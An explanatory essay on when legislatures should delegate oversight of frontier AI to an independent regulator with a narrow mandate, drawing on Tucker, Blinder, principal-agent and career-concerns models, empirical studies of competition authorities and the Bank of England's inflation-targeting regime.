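# Independent regulators with narrow mandates for AI safety: when delegating oversight is justified

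## What an independent regulator is, and the tests for creating one

An independent regulator is a public body that makes rules for an industry, or decides individual cases under them, without day-to-day direction from elected politicians. Legislators create it by statute and give it a mandate, meaning one or more objectives it must pursue. In doing so, they delegate decisions to it on terms that the legislature can change by passing a new law. Central banks are the best-known example, and in Britain the regulators of financial conduct, communications and the utilities have a similar status.

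Advanced AI has raised the question of whether to create another independent regulator. The companies that build the most capable models currently judge for themselves whether a model is safe to release, and they apply different safety thresholds, according to evidence given to a House of Commons committee and summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A legislator who wants to end that arrangement has to choose whether a minister should decide instead, or a body that the minister cannot overrule.

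Current proposals assign oversight to different bodies. The Commons committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, the government's AI Security Institute to supply technical evidence, and a new statutory regulator to enforce the limits, with power to delay or prohibit a release. In the United States, a bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* would have the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, review models for 30 days before release, with the option of 30 more. Another, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, would require the Department of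 Commerce to take its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release.

All of these schemes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so a statute needs a proxy that a lawyer can apply. The shutdown bill covers a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Other schemes count the arithmetic operations used in training, which, as Lawfare points out, measure scale and not capability. Testers use dangerous-capability evaluations to check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The intelligence agency's reviews, for instance, would look for capabilities that enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Someone must still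 decide how much risk to accept, and the case for or against an independent regulator depends heavily on who makes that decision.

### Three kinds of public body

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, gives the most detailed account of when a democracy should create such bodies. He says an independent body has three attributes. It controls its policy instruments. Its policymakers have job security, usually through removal protection, a legal rule that officials can be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. It also controls its budget, or at least does not have to request money every year. If any one of these is missing, politicians can easily get around the other two. A minister who cannot give orders can still dismiss an official who ignores the minister's wishes, and a legislature that can neither give orders nor dismiss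 officials can still cut the body's funding.

The regulator is free to choose the means, but the law still sets the goal. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a commentary on Tucker's book, describes this division in central bankers' terms as instrument independence without goal independence.

Insulation, meaning the legal and financial protections that make a body independent, comes in degrees, and Tucker sorts American bodies by how much they have. The Environmental Protection Agency is an executive agency, so the president can fire its leaders at will. This gives the president day-to-day leverage over the agency and gives its decisions some democratic legitimacy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, is only partly insulated. Its commissioners had job protection when Tucker wrote, but Congress votes on its budget every year,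 which gives Congress some control over it. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is free of both kinds of control. American lawyers call both the SEC and the Federal Reserve "independent agencies", and Tucker thinks this loose usage has impoverished the American debate.

His classification reflects American law as of 2018. The president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, as Lawfare notes, so the SEC has lost much of what set it apart from an executive agency.

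### Why expertise is not enough

Tucker argues in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, for The Regulatory Review, that technical complexity, which many people would cite to defend an independent AI regulator, is not a sufficient reason to create one. An expert body could instead publish its advice and leave the decision to a politician. The AI Security Institute would have roughly that role under the Commons committee's plan. A minister who ignored the published advice would be under pressure to explain why, but the decision would still belong to someone voters can remove.

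A government has a credible commitment problem when people doubt its promise because they know it will later have reason to break it. Advice cannot solve this problem. Suppose a government promises low inflation. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, explains why it would be tempted to break that promise. Fighting inflation raises unemployment for a while, well before the benefit arrives, and an election may fall in between. If firms and workers expect the government to give way, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the promise fails even if the minister meant it. An adviser can only warn the minister about the temptation, whereas giving the decision to someone who does not face the election removes that particular temptation, though perhaps not others.

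Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, complains that much of the economic literature simply assumes unelected officials will keep the promise better than elected politicians would. His own explanation, which builds on work by the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, is that officials who care about their standing with the public and their profession will stick to the mandate if doing so earns them that standing. This works only if they value that esteem above popularity, their own idea of the public good and their next job, and if other people can tell whether they have fulfilled the mandate.

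A regulator whose staff come from an industry, or hope to work there next, may drift into capture, serving the industry instead of the public. Insulating the regulator from ministers does not prevent this. The American Interest's review of *Unelected Power* (2018) cites the international rules on bank capital as a warning. The experts behind them came largely from the regulated institutions, and the version completed in 2004 let banks calculate their own capital requirements from internal risk models, within some minimum rules. Banks then underestimated their risks. The reviewer thinks the rules contributed significantly to the financial crisis that followed.

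### When to delegate

Tucker admits that commitment problems occur in every part of government. If they were enough to justify independence, a legislature could delegate nearly everything. He therefore adds two more criteria, and in the short version of his argument a task must meet all three.

The public must have broadly settled preferences about the body's purpose. No one seriously campaigns for volatile inflation or more financial crises, but Tucker thinks the constituency for environmental policy is badly fractured. There must also be a problem of credible commitment. Finally, the body must not have to make major choices about society's values or about which groups end up better or worse off. Tucker does not derive this last criterion from economics. He bases it on what citizens of representative democracies already believe about who should make such choices, so readers who don't share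 that belief will find it weaker than the other two.

The full list in Tucker's book, which Money and Banking reprints, has seven criteria. The additions include requirements that people confidently expect the agency's instruments to work, that a community of outside experts can check them, and that the legislature's committees can oversee both the agency and the regime. Wide public debate must come before delegation. The reviewer in The American Interest suspects that governments rarely meet these criteria, and reads Tucker as offering a guide to good practice, since delegation will continue whatever theorists think.

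A body can also be fully independent and still fail the tests for granting independence. Tucker's example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis with a single director and funding from outside the annual budget. It was fully independent by his definition, but its objectives were vague and conflicting, and consumer protection divides the American parties. The arrangement was not very stable either. After the 2016 election, the president's budget director took over as the bureau's acting head.

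### Writing the mandate

Tucker's main design rule is that a legislature that has decided to delegate should set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. The rule follows from the reason for delegating. As Tucker puts it, "Ostensibly committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all". If a central bank is told to achieve a stated annual rate of inflation, anyone with the published figures can see whether it has missed the target. An instruction to maintain price stability and full employment over the medium to long term leaves room for argument about almost any outcome.

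Many real mandates are like the second. American law requires the federal energy regulator to ensure that charges are "just and reasonable". It requires the SEC to protect investors, to keep markets fair, orderly and efficient, and to help companies raise capital, without ranking the three. Under such a mandate, whoever appoints the chair can choose the policy. Tucker noted in 2018 that the Trump administration had appointed an SEC chair who planned to shift the emphasis towards raising capital, which required no change to the statute. A narrow mandate prevents this by specifying one objective, or by clearly ranking one above the rest, so that the agency may pursue the others only as far as the first allows.

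Legislators have to understand the wording of the mandate they vote for. Tucker doubts that they could explain the equilibrium real interest rate, which is central to many monetary policy formulas, but he expects that they could tell a constituent why low and stable inflation is good. If they do not understand what they have delegated, they cannot ask useful questions about it later.

Clear wording does not help much if the evidence stays secret. Bank supervisors say they cannot publish the condition of an individual bank because doing so might start a run. Legislators therefore discover that supervision was poor only after a bank has collapsed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime. He proposes that politicians approve a standard of resilience, which would set how severe a shock the financial system must withstand while still providing its core services. Overseers could then ask whether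 the system meets the standard without waiting for a crisis.

Legislatures often give an agency several jobs. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which Congress set up in 2008 to oversee the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, must extend home ownership, limit losses and protect financial stability. Easier lending serves the first aim but endangers the other two, and every compromise between them has winners and losers. Congress had in effect handed these political choices to a single agency head who was hard to remove.

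Tucker would give one agency several missions only if they are closely connected, each meets the delegation criteria by itself, and combining them promises materially better results than separate bodies would achieve. A central bank that supervises banks as well as setting interest rates arguably meets these conditions, because it lends to banks in a crisis and needs to know which are sound. Even then, each mission should have its own objective and its own committee, with most members sitting on that committee alone and a minority sitting on all of them. The separation addresses the tendency of people with two jobs to put their effort into the more visible one, a familiar weakness of organisations that economists have also modelled formally.

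Other rules concern the use of power. Committee members should have equal votes and long, staggered terms, so that no single politician can appoint a full set of allies. An independent body should not write criminal law or impose ruinous fines. If it reaches the limit of its powers in an emergency, only elected politicians should extend them. It should also consult those politicians before using existing powers in a way that no legislator contemplated. Tucker thinks the European Central Bank failed to do this.

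### The democratic objection

Voters cannot dismiss the head of an independent authority as they can a government, and some critics reject such authorities for that reason alone. Tucker accepts the premise, writing in The Regulatory Review that "we cannot vote out our unelected governors". Elections normally let people punish a failing government without losing faith in the system of government. He fears that when the officials who fail are ones voters cannot remove, people slowly lose trust in the system itself.

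His reply divides accountability between the agency and the legislators. The agency answers to the legislature for its stewardship, meaning how well it has pursued its objective. Legislators answer to voters for the regime, meaning their decisions to create the agency, set its objective and leave both in place. Politicians may even keep a power to override the agency, provided that the statute spells it out and they use it openly. A government can then break its commitment, but it will face a public dispute in which voters can take sides.

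Blinder reaches much the same conclusion by comparing Congress to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. Congress bound itself by a democratic vote and can free itself by another. Blinder insists that "Delegated authority must be retrievable", though only under extreme circumstances. When he wrote, Congress had never overturned a monetary policy decision of the Federal Reserve.

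The weak point in this reply is the legislature. Tucker himself doubts that Congress will do its part, because its members save time and avoid blame by giving agencies vague instructions. The reviewer in The American Interest worries instead about what legislators do when they are angry. Oversight driven by anger does not reward an agency for keeping to its mandate. After the 2008 crisis, a bill to audit the Federal Reserve gathered 320 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives. Congress ordered an audit in 2010, but the campaign continued under a congressman who had published a book called *End the Fed*.

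Some scholars dispute the premise that Tucker concedes. Jackson (2024), in *Administration as Democratic Trustee Representation*, argues against the view that an agency acts legitimately only when it mechanically applies the voters' will as Congress has written it into statute. Feinstein (2024) gave participants descriptions of policies, varied the procedures that had produced them, and asked how legitimate each policy was. Participants rated policies as more legitimate when insulated, expert decision-makers had made them, and public participation may also have raised the ratings. This is some evidence against the claim that voters reject technocrats, but it does not address the objection, which is about whether voters have a remedy when technocrats fail.

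Leaving oversight to the executive deserves the same scrutiny as delegating it to an independent regulator. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that in American AI policy it is unclear which agency should judge whether companies have kept their safety commitments, and that the executive can impose heavy sanctions without publishing its reasons. Voters would struggle to hold even an elected president to account for a decision whose reasons they never see.

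### Interest rates and income tax

Setting interest rates comes close to passing Tucker's tests. The purpose is settled, a legislature can write the objective as a number, and monetary policy is the textbook example of a commitment problem. A rate change affects borrowers and savers differently, but it acts on the whole economy and is not designed to target particular groups. Tucker adds a constitutional argument that applies only to money. Surprise inflation works like a tax because it reduces the real value of government debt, so a government that controlled the money supply could raise revenue without asking the legislature.

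Even so, the fit is imperfect. The Federal Reserve has two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and Blinder observes that two of its policymakers with identical forecasts may still disagree because one minds unemployment more, which is a value judgment made by officials. The economist Larry Summers told Tucker in 2017 that the case for independence might have lapsed, because inflation was then too low, so the old temptation to inflate mattered less, and monetary policy had moved closer to questions that elected politicians normally decide. Tucker replied that politicians would have found it hard to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because low rates anger savers, who tend to vote, and no one would have trusted a government not to inflate away its debts.

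Income tax fails the tests for delegation, even though Blinder finds that it resembles monetary policy in several ways: it needs experts, its effects take years to appear, and the disadvantages of a reform arrive before the benefits. The difference is that tax rules assign gains and losses to identifiable people. Blinder says legislators should decide, for example, whether to adopt a lower tax on capital gains that would encourage investment but favour the wealthy. Tucker gives tax and social security as examples of what an independent body should not decide.

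Blinder also argued that interest groups do the most damage where a policy has identifiable winners, which is a reason to take the details away from politicians. Without quite endorsing the idea, he sketched an independent tax authority. Congress would choose what to tax, which activities to encourage and what distribution of income to aim for, and officials with fixed terms would work out the rest. Tucker's advice for central banks is similar: legislators should build any major distributive effects into the delegation rather than leave them to officials' discretion. The two differ on how much of the distributional question a legislature can settle in advance. For income tax, it probably can't settle enough, since every allowance and threshold raises the question again. The Commons committee has proposed a similar division for AI, in which ministers would set the acceptable level of risk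 and a regulator would enforce it. It is likewise doubtful how much ministers can settle before a particular model comes up for release.

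## What economic models say about giving an agency one task or several

Tucker's criteria combine economics with a view of what democracy requires. Economists have also studied the narrower question of whether an elected politician or an appointed official will do a particular job better, given what motivates each. Their models also help explain why giving an agency a second task can weaken its work on the first.

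In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini compare a politician and a senior official doing the same job. They think the usual argument for delegation, which is based on inflation, is incomplete, because governments also face commitment problems in taxation but almost never hand it to independent officials. In their model, the difference is that voters judge the politician at an election, while professional peers and possible future employers judge the official by how well the agency has met its stated goals. Tucker's account of official motives builds on this work.

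### Talent, effort and luck

The result of a policy is the sum of three things:

result = talent + effort + noise

Noise covers everything outside the policymaker's control. Talent and noise both follow a bell curve, and the variance of each measures its spread. The policymaker chooses how much effort to put in before knowing their own talent for the job. Everyone then sees the result, but no one can tell how much of it came from talent, effort or noise. Effort can also stand for restraint, since a policymaker who takes fewer private benefits from office leaves more for the public.

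The official wants to look talented. Observers know roughly how much effort to expect, so they subtract it from the result and credit part of any surprise to talent. If talent accounts for half of the variation in results, a result one unit better than expected raises their estimate of the official's talent by half a unit. An extra unit of effort is therefore worth half a unit of reputation, and the official adds effort until the next unit would cost more than that. Suppose that effort of size a costs a²/2, which makes the cost of the next unit equal to a. Then:

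official's effort = var(talent) / (var(talent) + var(noise))

This effort does not mislead observers, because they expect exactly this much. The official still cannot ease off, because observers would take the worse result as a sign of less talent.

The politician only has to clear a threshold. Voters compare the incumbent with what an average replacement would deliver, and they re-elect an incumbent who does better. Beating the threshold by a wide margin earns nothing extra, so effort matters only when the result would otherwise have been close. Close results are less likely when talent and noise vary a lot. If the value of holding office is set at 1, the politician's effort equals the height of the bell curve at its centre:

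politician's effort = 1 / √(2π × (var(talent) + var(noise)))

Alesina and Tabellini give no numerical examples, so the values here are made up to illustrate the formulas. The ideal effort in every row is 1, the level at which one more unit would bring no net benefit.

| Variance of talent | Variance of noise | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
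| 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

When talent and noise vary equally, the official works much harder than the politician. A good result is fairly strong evidence of talent, so the official has a reason to produce one.

When the variance of talent drops to 0.1, policymakers are nearly all equally able. The official now makes little effort, because even an excellent result would not persuade observers that he or she is exceptional. The politician works harder than before, because results vary less by chance and effort is more likely to decide the election. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials suit jobs in which ability varies widely, as it usually does in difficult ones, and that politicians suit jobs that most people could do with effort. Officials have a stronger reason to appear talented, but Alesina and Tabellini do not assume that they are more talented on average.

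When the variance of noise rises to 9, both work less, and the politician moves slightly ahead of the official. Alesina and Tabellini find that noise weakens both kinds of policymaker, and they do not treat poor monitoring as a general argument for either. They are right not to, because the ranking depends on how much the official values reputation and how much the politician values office, both of which they set at 1 for convenience. With those values and a talent variance of 1, the official falls behind once the variance of noise passes about 5.3. If the official cared twice as much about reputation, that point would move to about 24.

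The amount of noise may also depend on who is judging. Professional peers can assess a technical decision better than voters can, which strengthens the case for giving technical jobs to officials. According to the paper, governments broadly follow this pattern when they delegate the management of public debt or the regulation of utilities. Foreign policy is an exception, because it takes unusual ability but politicians almost always run it.

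### Dividing the gains

Tucker would keep distributional choices away from independent bodies because of what citizens believe about democracy. Alesina and Tabellini consider the same issue through incentives and are less definite. In their example, a policy produces benefits to be divided among three voters. A politician needs only two votes, so he gives half the benefits to each of two voters and nothing to the third. Those two expect him to do the same next time but cannot predict what a challenger would do, so they may re-elect him even if he has performed rather badly.

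The politician can therefore put in less effort. If the average and variance of talent are both 1 and there is no noise, his effort in the model is 0.36, compared with 0.40 when he has nothing to redistribute. His chance of re-election rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent.

The official's effort does not change, because peers judge the official by the size of the whole cake. Voters who do not yet know which group they will belong to prefer the official if the law can require equal shares and people trust the official to obey. If the official would divide the cake arbitrarily, voters who dislike risk prefer the politician, who at least has to include two of the three groups. In India, an independent commission distributes revenue among the states by set criteria such as poverty, while a second commission, made up of politicians, does a similar job. Alesina and Tabellini cite a study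 by the economist Stuti Khemani, who found that the independent commission's transfers were more consistent with fairness between states.

The answer depends on whether legislators can define a fair division in advance. This is also the difficulty with Blinder's independent tax authority, since a complete tax code is much harder to write than a formula for sharing revenue among states.

### Several tasks, and who decides to delegate

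Alesina and Tabellini (2008), in the second part of *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, extend the comparison to policymakers with more than one task. They prefer politicians where the public's priorities may change. An official's mandate has to set goals in advance, and an official who gets credit for meeting them will keep pursuing them after those priorities change, whereas a politician facing election will follow the voters. This helps explain why ministers keep control of foreign policy. A legislature can regain some flexibility by letting ministers reset the official's goals from time to time, but frequent changes would leave the official with little independence.

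In these models, politicians are also the better choice where policies depend on one another or where the losers need compensation. A government that closes a polluting factory can offer the town a new road or a tax concession, but an environmental regulator cannot.

Officials do better where politicians are tempted to put the short term first, or where vested interests have a lot at stake. An industry's large stake is therefore a reason to use an independent body to regulate it. But there is also a case for keeping ministers in charge if the public has not decided what it wants from the industry, or if strict rules would leave some regions needing help.

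In practice politicians decide what to delegate, and their interests differ from the public's. *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2005) models which policies a politician would delegate if he cared about re-election and the private benefits of office. He would keep redistributive policies, which help him build a winning coalition, and policies that attract campaign contributions. He would delegate risky policies so that someone else takes the blame if they fail. The paper suggests that central banks often serve as scapegoats in this way. If this is right, a government's decision to make an agency independent is weak evidence that the task was suitable for independence.

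### When only one of two tasks can be measured

In the models so far, observers judge the official on everything that matters. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when they can measure only part of the work. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

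The same thing can happen to a safety inspector. Suppose she is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and does not mind how she divides them between completing inspections and investigating unusual faults. Her agency can count completed inspections but cannot measure how thoroughly she investigates faults. Let the value of her week be the square root of the product of the hours spent on each task, so that neither task has any value without the other. On a fixed salary, she will follow an instruction to spend 20 hours on each, and the value is 20. The agency then introduces a small bonus for each completed inspection. Both tasks take the same effort per hour, but only inspections earn a bonus, so she spends all 40 hours on them. The agency counts more completed inspections, but the value of her work falls to zero.

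Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that when an unmeasured task is essential and competes with the measured one for the worker's attention, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker does not mind taking risks. They offer this to explain why performance pay is much rarer than simpler theories predict.

In less extreme cases, some bonus for measured work is worth paying. Its size depends on the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces, and it should be smaller still if the worker dislikes risk. If the tasks help each other, the displacement disappears. For example, an inspector who visits more sites may find it easier to recognise an unusual fault, so rewarding visits also improves fault detection. Adding a second task to a mandate is therefore most dangerous when it competes with the first for the same people's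 time. This gives some support to Tucker's condition that an agency's missions should be closely connected, although connected missions can still compete.

One remedy is to divide the work differently. In a two-worker version of the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that each task should have one person responsible for it, with one worker taking the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other taking the hardest. The employer can then strongly reward measured performance without drawing effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure. Separate agencies, or separate divisions within one agency, could split their tasks the same way.

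The remedy works only if the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that a factory worker paid by the piece may always be able to trade quality for speed, since both belong to the same piece of work. A regulator that has to decide applications both quickly and carefully has the same problem, because it cannot make one official responsible for speed and another for care on the same application.

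Employers can also restrict what people do instead of rewarding them. In the model, the harder it is to measure how well someone does their main job, the more outside activities the employer should forbid. The paper suggests that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to poor measurement. By the same logic, a regulator whose results are hard to see has more reason than most to limit its officials' outside business interests.

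### Too many missions, or unclear ones

Regulators rarely pay their heads by results, so the inspector's bonus is only an analogy. In the second part of *The Economics of Career Concerns* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole studied government officials who work for reputation instead. In their model, officials make less effort overall when they have more missions or when outsiders are unsure what the missions are.

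Alesina and Tabellini's formula can illustrate the effect of adding missions, though more crudely than the original model does. When talent and noise both had a variance of 1, the official's effort was 0.50. Suppose the agency takes on a second mission that adds its own noise, also with a variance of 1, to the overall record and reveals nothing new about the agency head's talent. Talent then accounts for a third of the variation in the record instead of half, and effort falls to 0.33. If observers can judge each mission separately, effort on the first need not fall in this way, which supports Tucker's rule that every mission should have its own objective and committee.

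A vague mandate has a similar effect. The SEC, for example, has unranked duties to protect investors and to help companies raise capital. If companies raise less money one year, the agency's leaders may be incompetent, or they may have decided to put investors first. Observers cannot tell which, so they learn less about the leaders' ability from either figure, and the leaders gain less by improving either one. A narrow mandate removes this ambiguity, but it does not help if the single objective is hard to observe, because the noise in the formula is still there.

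### Decision-makers whom no one can dismiss

All these officials work hard because someone is evaluating them. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole asked when it is better to let officials decide without being evaluated. They compared politicians, who can lose an election, with "judges", who cannot be removed. Both want to do what they think is right, but politicians also want to stay in office.

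Elections let the public remove officials who do not share its interests, but they also tempt politicians to pander, meaning to choose the popular option even when they know it is wrong. Suppose the popular option is right 60 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of officials share the public's interests and know the right answer. If the election comes before anyone learns which option was right, a politician desperate to keep office chooses the popular one and is right 60 per cent of the time. A judge, who has no reason to pander, is right 75 per cent of the time. If the popular option were right 80 per cent of the time, the politician would do better than the judge.

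The case for unaccountable decision-makers is therefore strongest where voters know little about the question, learning about it is hard, and the consequences appear slowly. Faster feedback weakens the case, because politicians who expect voters to learn the truth before the election have less to gain by pandering. Alesina and Tabellini note that Maskin and Tirole also see a reason to prefer judges because a majority may take from a minority, and judges who don't need the majority's votes have less reason to help it.

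These conditions describe much safety regulation, but they create a difficulty for Tucker's approach, which relies on monitoring by outsiders. Maskin and Tirole find independence most useful where monitoring is slow and difficult. They disagree because they make different assumptions about officials. Monitoring matters less if officials want to do the right thing anyway than if they want to be admired for it, since admiration requires someone who can see whether they have done it.

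### How far officials care about their reputation

Alesina and Tabellini concede that their politician and official are "straw men" and that many real cases lie in between. A central banker comes closest to their official, since he has a clear mandate and works largely free of political interference. Pride and concern for his legacy can motivate him even when he has no further career ambitions. Alesina and Tabellini point out that Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had retired and needed no further job, but surely still cared what people thought of his record.

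The result depends heavily on how much officials value their reputation. If the official in the table's first row valued it half as much, effort would fall from 0.50 to 0.25, slightly below the politician's 0.28. The model provides no basis for choosing between the two values. It also covers only top officials. According to the paper, looking talented matters less to lower-ranking staff because they have secure jobs and win promotion partly by seniority. At most regulators, these staff carry out inspections.

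It also matters whose opinion officials care about. The model assumes that observers judge officials by the agency's stated goals. But a regulator who hopes for a job in the industry may care more about the opinion of its executives, who could see a lenient decision as good judgment. Wanting a good reputation would then push the regulator towards capture. An official planning to enter politics would have reason to seek popularity and behave more like the model's politician.

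Some economists and political scientists instead study officials who care about the policy itself. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue that only such "zealots", protected by long tenure, will acquire expertise, because doing so takes effort and the expertise may be useless in another job. Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, reply that regulatory expertise is useful elsewhere, particularly in the regulated industry. This gives ordinary officials a reason to learn, but the prospect of industry jobs can also lead to capture.

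### Evidence from competition authorities

Koop and Hanretty then tested whether more independent agencies do better work. They chose competition authorities, which police cartels and mergers, because competition policy mainly corrects markets that already exist. In network industries such as telecommunications, governments often set up a regulator while opening the market to competition, which makes the regulator's effect hard to isolate. Their data contain 315 yearly observations of individual agencies from 2005 to 2014, covering 30 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

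Koop and Hanretty measured each agency's independence by 18 features of its statutes, such as how long the head serves, the grounds for dismissing board members and the source of the budget. For quality they used the one-to-five star ratings that the trade publication *Global Competition Review* awards each year. The ratings combine the judgment of the publication's staff with a survey of lawyers, economists and others who deal with the agencies. They reflect how well an agency investigates and analyses its cases. Koop and Hanretty preferred these ratings to prices or market shares, which depend on much besides the regulator.

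An agency that was average in every respect had a 20 per cent chance of earning four stars or more. Moving its independence into the top fifth raised the chance to just over 40 per cent, a bigger difference than adding 100 staff made. The estimate for independence allows for differences in staffing, legal powers, experience, EU membership and the general effectiveness of the country's government.

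The results for accountability are less favourable to Tucker's reliance on legislative oversight. Moving an agency into the top fifth for formal accountability to politicians lowered its chance of four stars to 11.6 per cent, though the effect was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. This accountability consisted mostly of duties to send plans, budgets and reports to government or parliament. Koop and Hanretty suggest that such routine duties may just add paperwork, or that agencies may anticipate what politicians want to read. They would still keep some of these duties for democratic legitimacy.

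Koop and Hanretty also looked at specialisation, which is closer to the question of one task or several. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole's model suggests that agencies should do better when more of their staff work on competition and fewer on jobs such as consumer protection. Koop and Hanretty found no clear benefit, as the estimated effect was positive but smaller than its margin of error. However, the share of staff is only a rough guide to the breadth of a mandate, and consumer protection may fit well enough with competition policy that combining them does little harm.

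The study has several limits. Only about one in seven of the experts the publication approached answered its survey, and lawyers who appear before an agency may admire qualities that the public would not. The ratings also hardly change from year to year, so the 315 observations contain much less information than 315 independent ones would. The pattern also has conspicuous exceptions. Germany's Federal Cartel Office reached five stars with low formal independence, while Mexico's competition commission, which from 2013 had the highest independence score in the study, earned three.

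More fundamentally, Koop and Hanretty left out authorities inside ministries, such as the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice. They compared more independent agencies with less independent ones, so their results do not show that an independent agency would do better than a minister's department. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) describes a comparison of national agencies in the European Union. These agencies differ greatly in independence but enforce the same competition law, so differences in the law are unlikely to explain differences in enforcement. The author did not find that delegation reliably improves enforcement.

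Legal independence may also differ from independence in practice. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, point out that the case for independent agencies assumes that legal protection gives them real freedom from politicians, that this freedom improves their decisions, and that better decisions improve outcomes. Their own work links legal protection to real freedom from politicians, at least in established democracies. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, nevertheless conclude that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for real independence, whether from politicians or from the industries an agency regulates.

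## The Bank of England: one numerical target and a public account of every miss

On 6 May 1997, Britain's new Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Until then the chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister, had set them. Gordon Brown, the new chancellor, kept the power to choose the inflation target. According to The Independent, the Bank's governor, Eddie George, said he would not have sought more independence, because setting the target was rightly a political matter.

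From the Bank of England's nationalisation in 1946 until 1998, no statute defined its objectives. Politicians and the Bank had both resisted changing this for years. *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025) recounts that Margaret Thatcher repeatedly turned down her chancellors' proposals for an independent bank because she did not want to transfer control to unelected officials. Salib and Ghazaleh suspect a less noble motive as well, since a government that sets interest rates can use them to help itself before an election. Senior Bank officials feared that a mandate written in law would restrict them.

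### The inflation bias

A simple model shows why a government that sincerely wants low inflation may fail to deliver it. Suppose the government dislikes inflation and would also like the economy to produce more than it normally does. It tries to minimise:

loss = π² + b(π − πᵉ − k)²

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and prices. Only inflation above πᵉ raises output, because employers then pay wages worth less than workers had bargained for. k is the extra output the government wants, and b is the weight it gives to output compared with inflation.

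Let b be 0.5 and k be 4. If people expect no inflation and the government delivers none, the loss is 8, all of it from the missing output. But once wages are fixed, the government can reduce the loss to 5.33 by letting inflation rise to 1.33 per cent, which raises output by the same amount. People who foresee this will not expect zero inflation. If they expect 1.33, the government's best choice becomes 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it rises again.

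To find where this stops, take expectations as given and choose the π that makes the loss smallest:

π + b(π − πᵉ − k) = 0

When people forecast inflation correctly, πᵉ equals π and the equation reduces to π = bk, so inflation settles at 2 per cent. Output is back at its normal level because nobody is surprised, and the loss is 12. If the government could have bound itself to zero inflation, the loss would have been 8.

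In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed a remedy, which was to give the job to someone who minds inflation more than the public does. An official with b = 0.1 produces inflation of only 0.4 per cent. Measured by the public's weights, the loss falls to 8.16, nearly as low as under a binding promise.

But this official will be too strict in a crisis. Suppose a jump in energy prices would cut output by 3 points. A policymaker with the public's weights would let inflation rise by 1 point so that output fell by only 2. Rogoff's official would accept only about 0.27 points of extra inflation and let output fall by 2.73. The larger the shocks, the more this strictness harms the public.

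It would be better to leave b alone and change k. An official who doesn't want to push output above its normal level has no reason to create surprise inflation, so the bias disappears, and the official responds to an energy shock as the public would choose. The British arrangement is closer to this than to Rogoff's. The government gives officials a target and expects them to take account of output when a shock pushes inflation away from it. But outsiders must then judge whether officials are responding sensibly to a shock or have started trying to push output above its normal level.

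### The arrangement in law

The *Bank of England Act 1998* gives the Bank two ranked objectives for monetary policy. It must maintain price stability and, "subject to that", support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. Brown originally wanted the Bank to have the same objectives as the Federal Reserve, whose two goals rank equally. Salib and Ghazaleh point out that the final wording draws much more on the European Central Bank's, which puts price stability first.

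The Treasury must define price stability at least once a year, publish its definition and lay a copy before Parliament. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, kept the target at 2 per cent a year on the consumer prices index (ABC Money, *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target*, 2026). The target is symmetric, so the Bank is supposed to treat inflation of 1 per cent as seriously as inflation of 3 per cent.

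A nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate by majority vote. The chancellor appoints four members, who must have relevant knowledge or experience. A Treasury observer may attend and speak but not vote, according to a Bank of England summary of the legislation. The Bank must publish minutes recording how each member voted, so outsiders can judge members individually. Tucker's theory, in which officials keep to a mandate for the sake of their reputation, depends on such information.

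If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target in either direction, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England*, the governor must explain why inflation has moved, what the committee is doing about it, how long the return to target should take, and how the committee has traded off inflation against fluctuations in output. If inflation is still outside the range three months later, the governor must write again.

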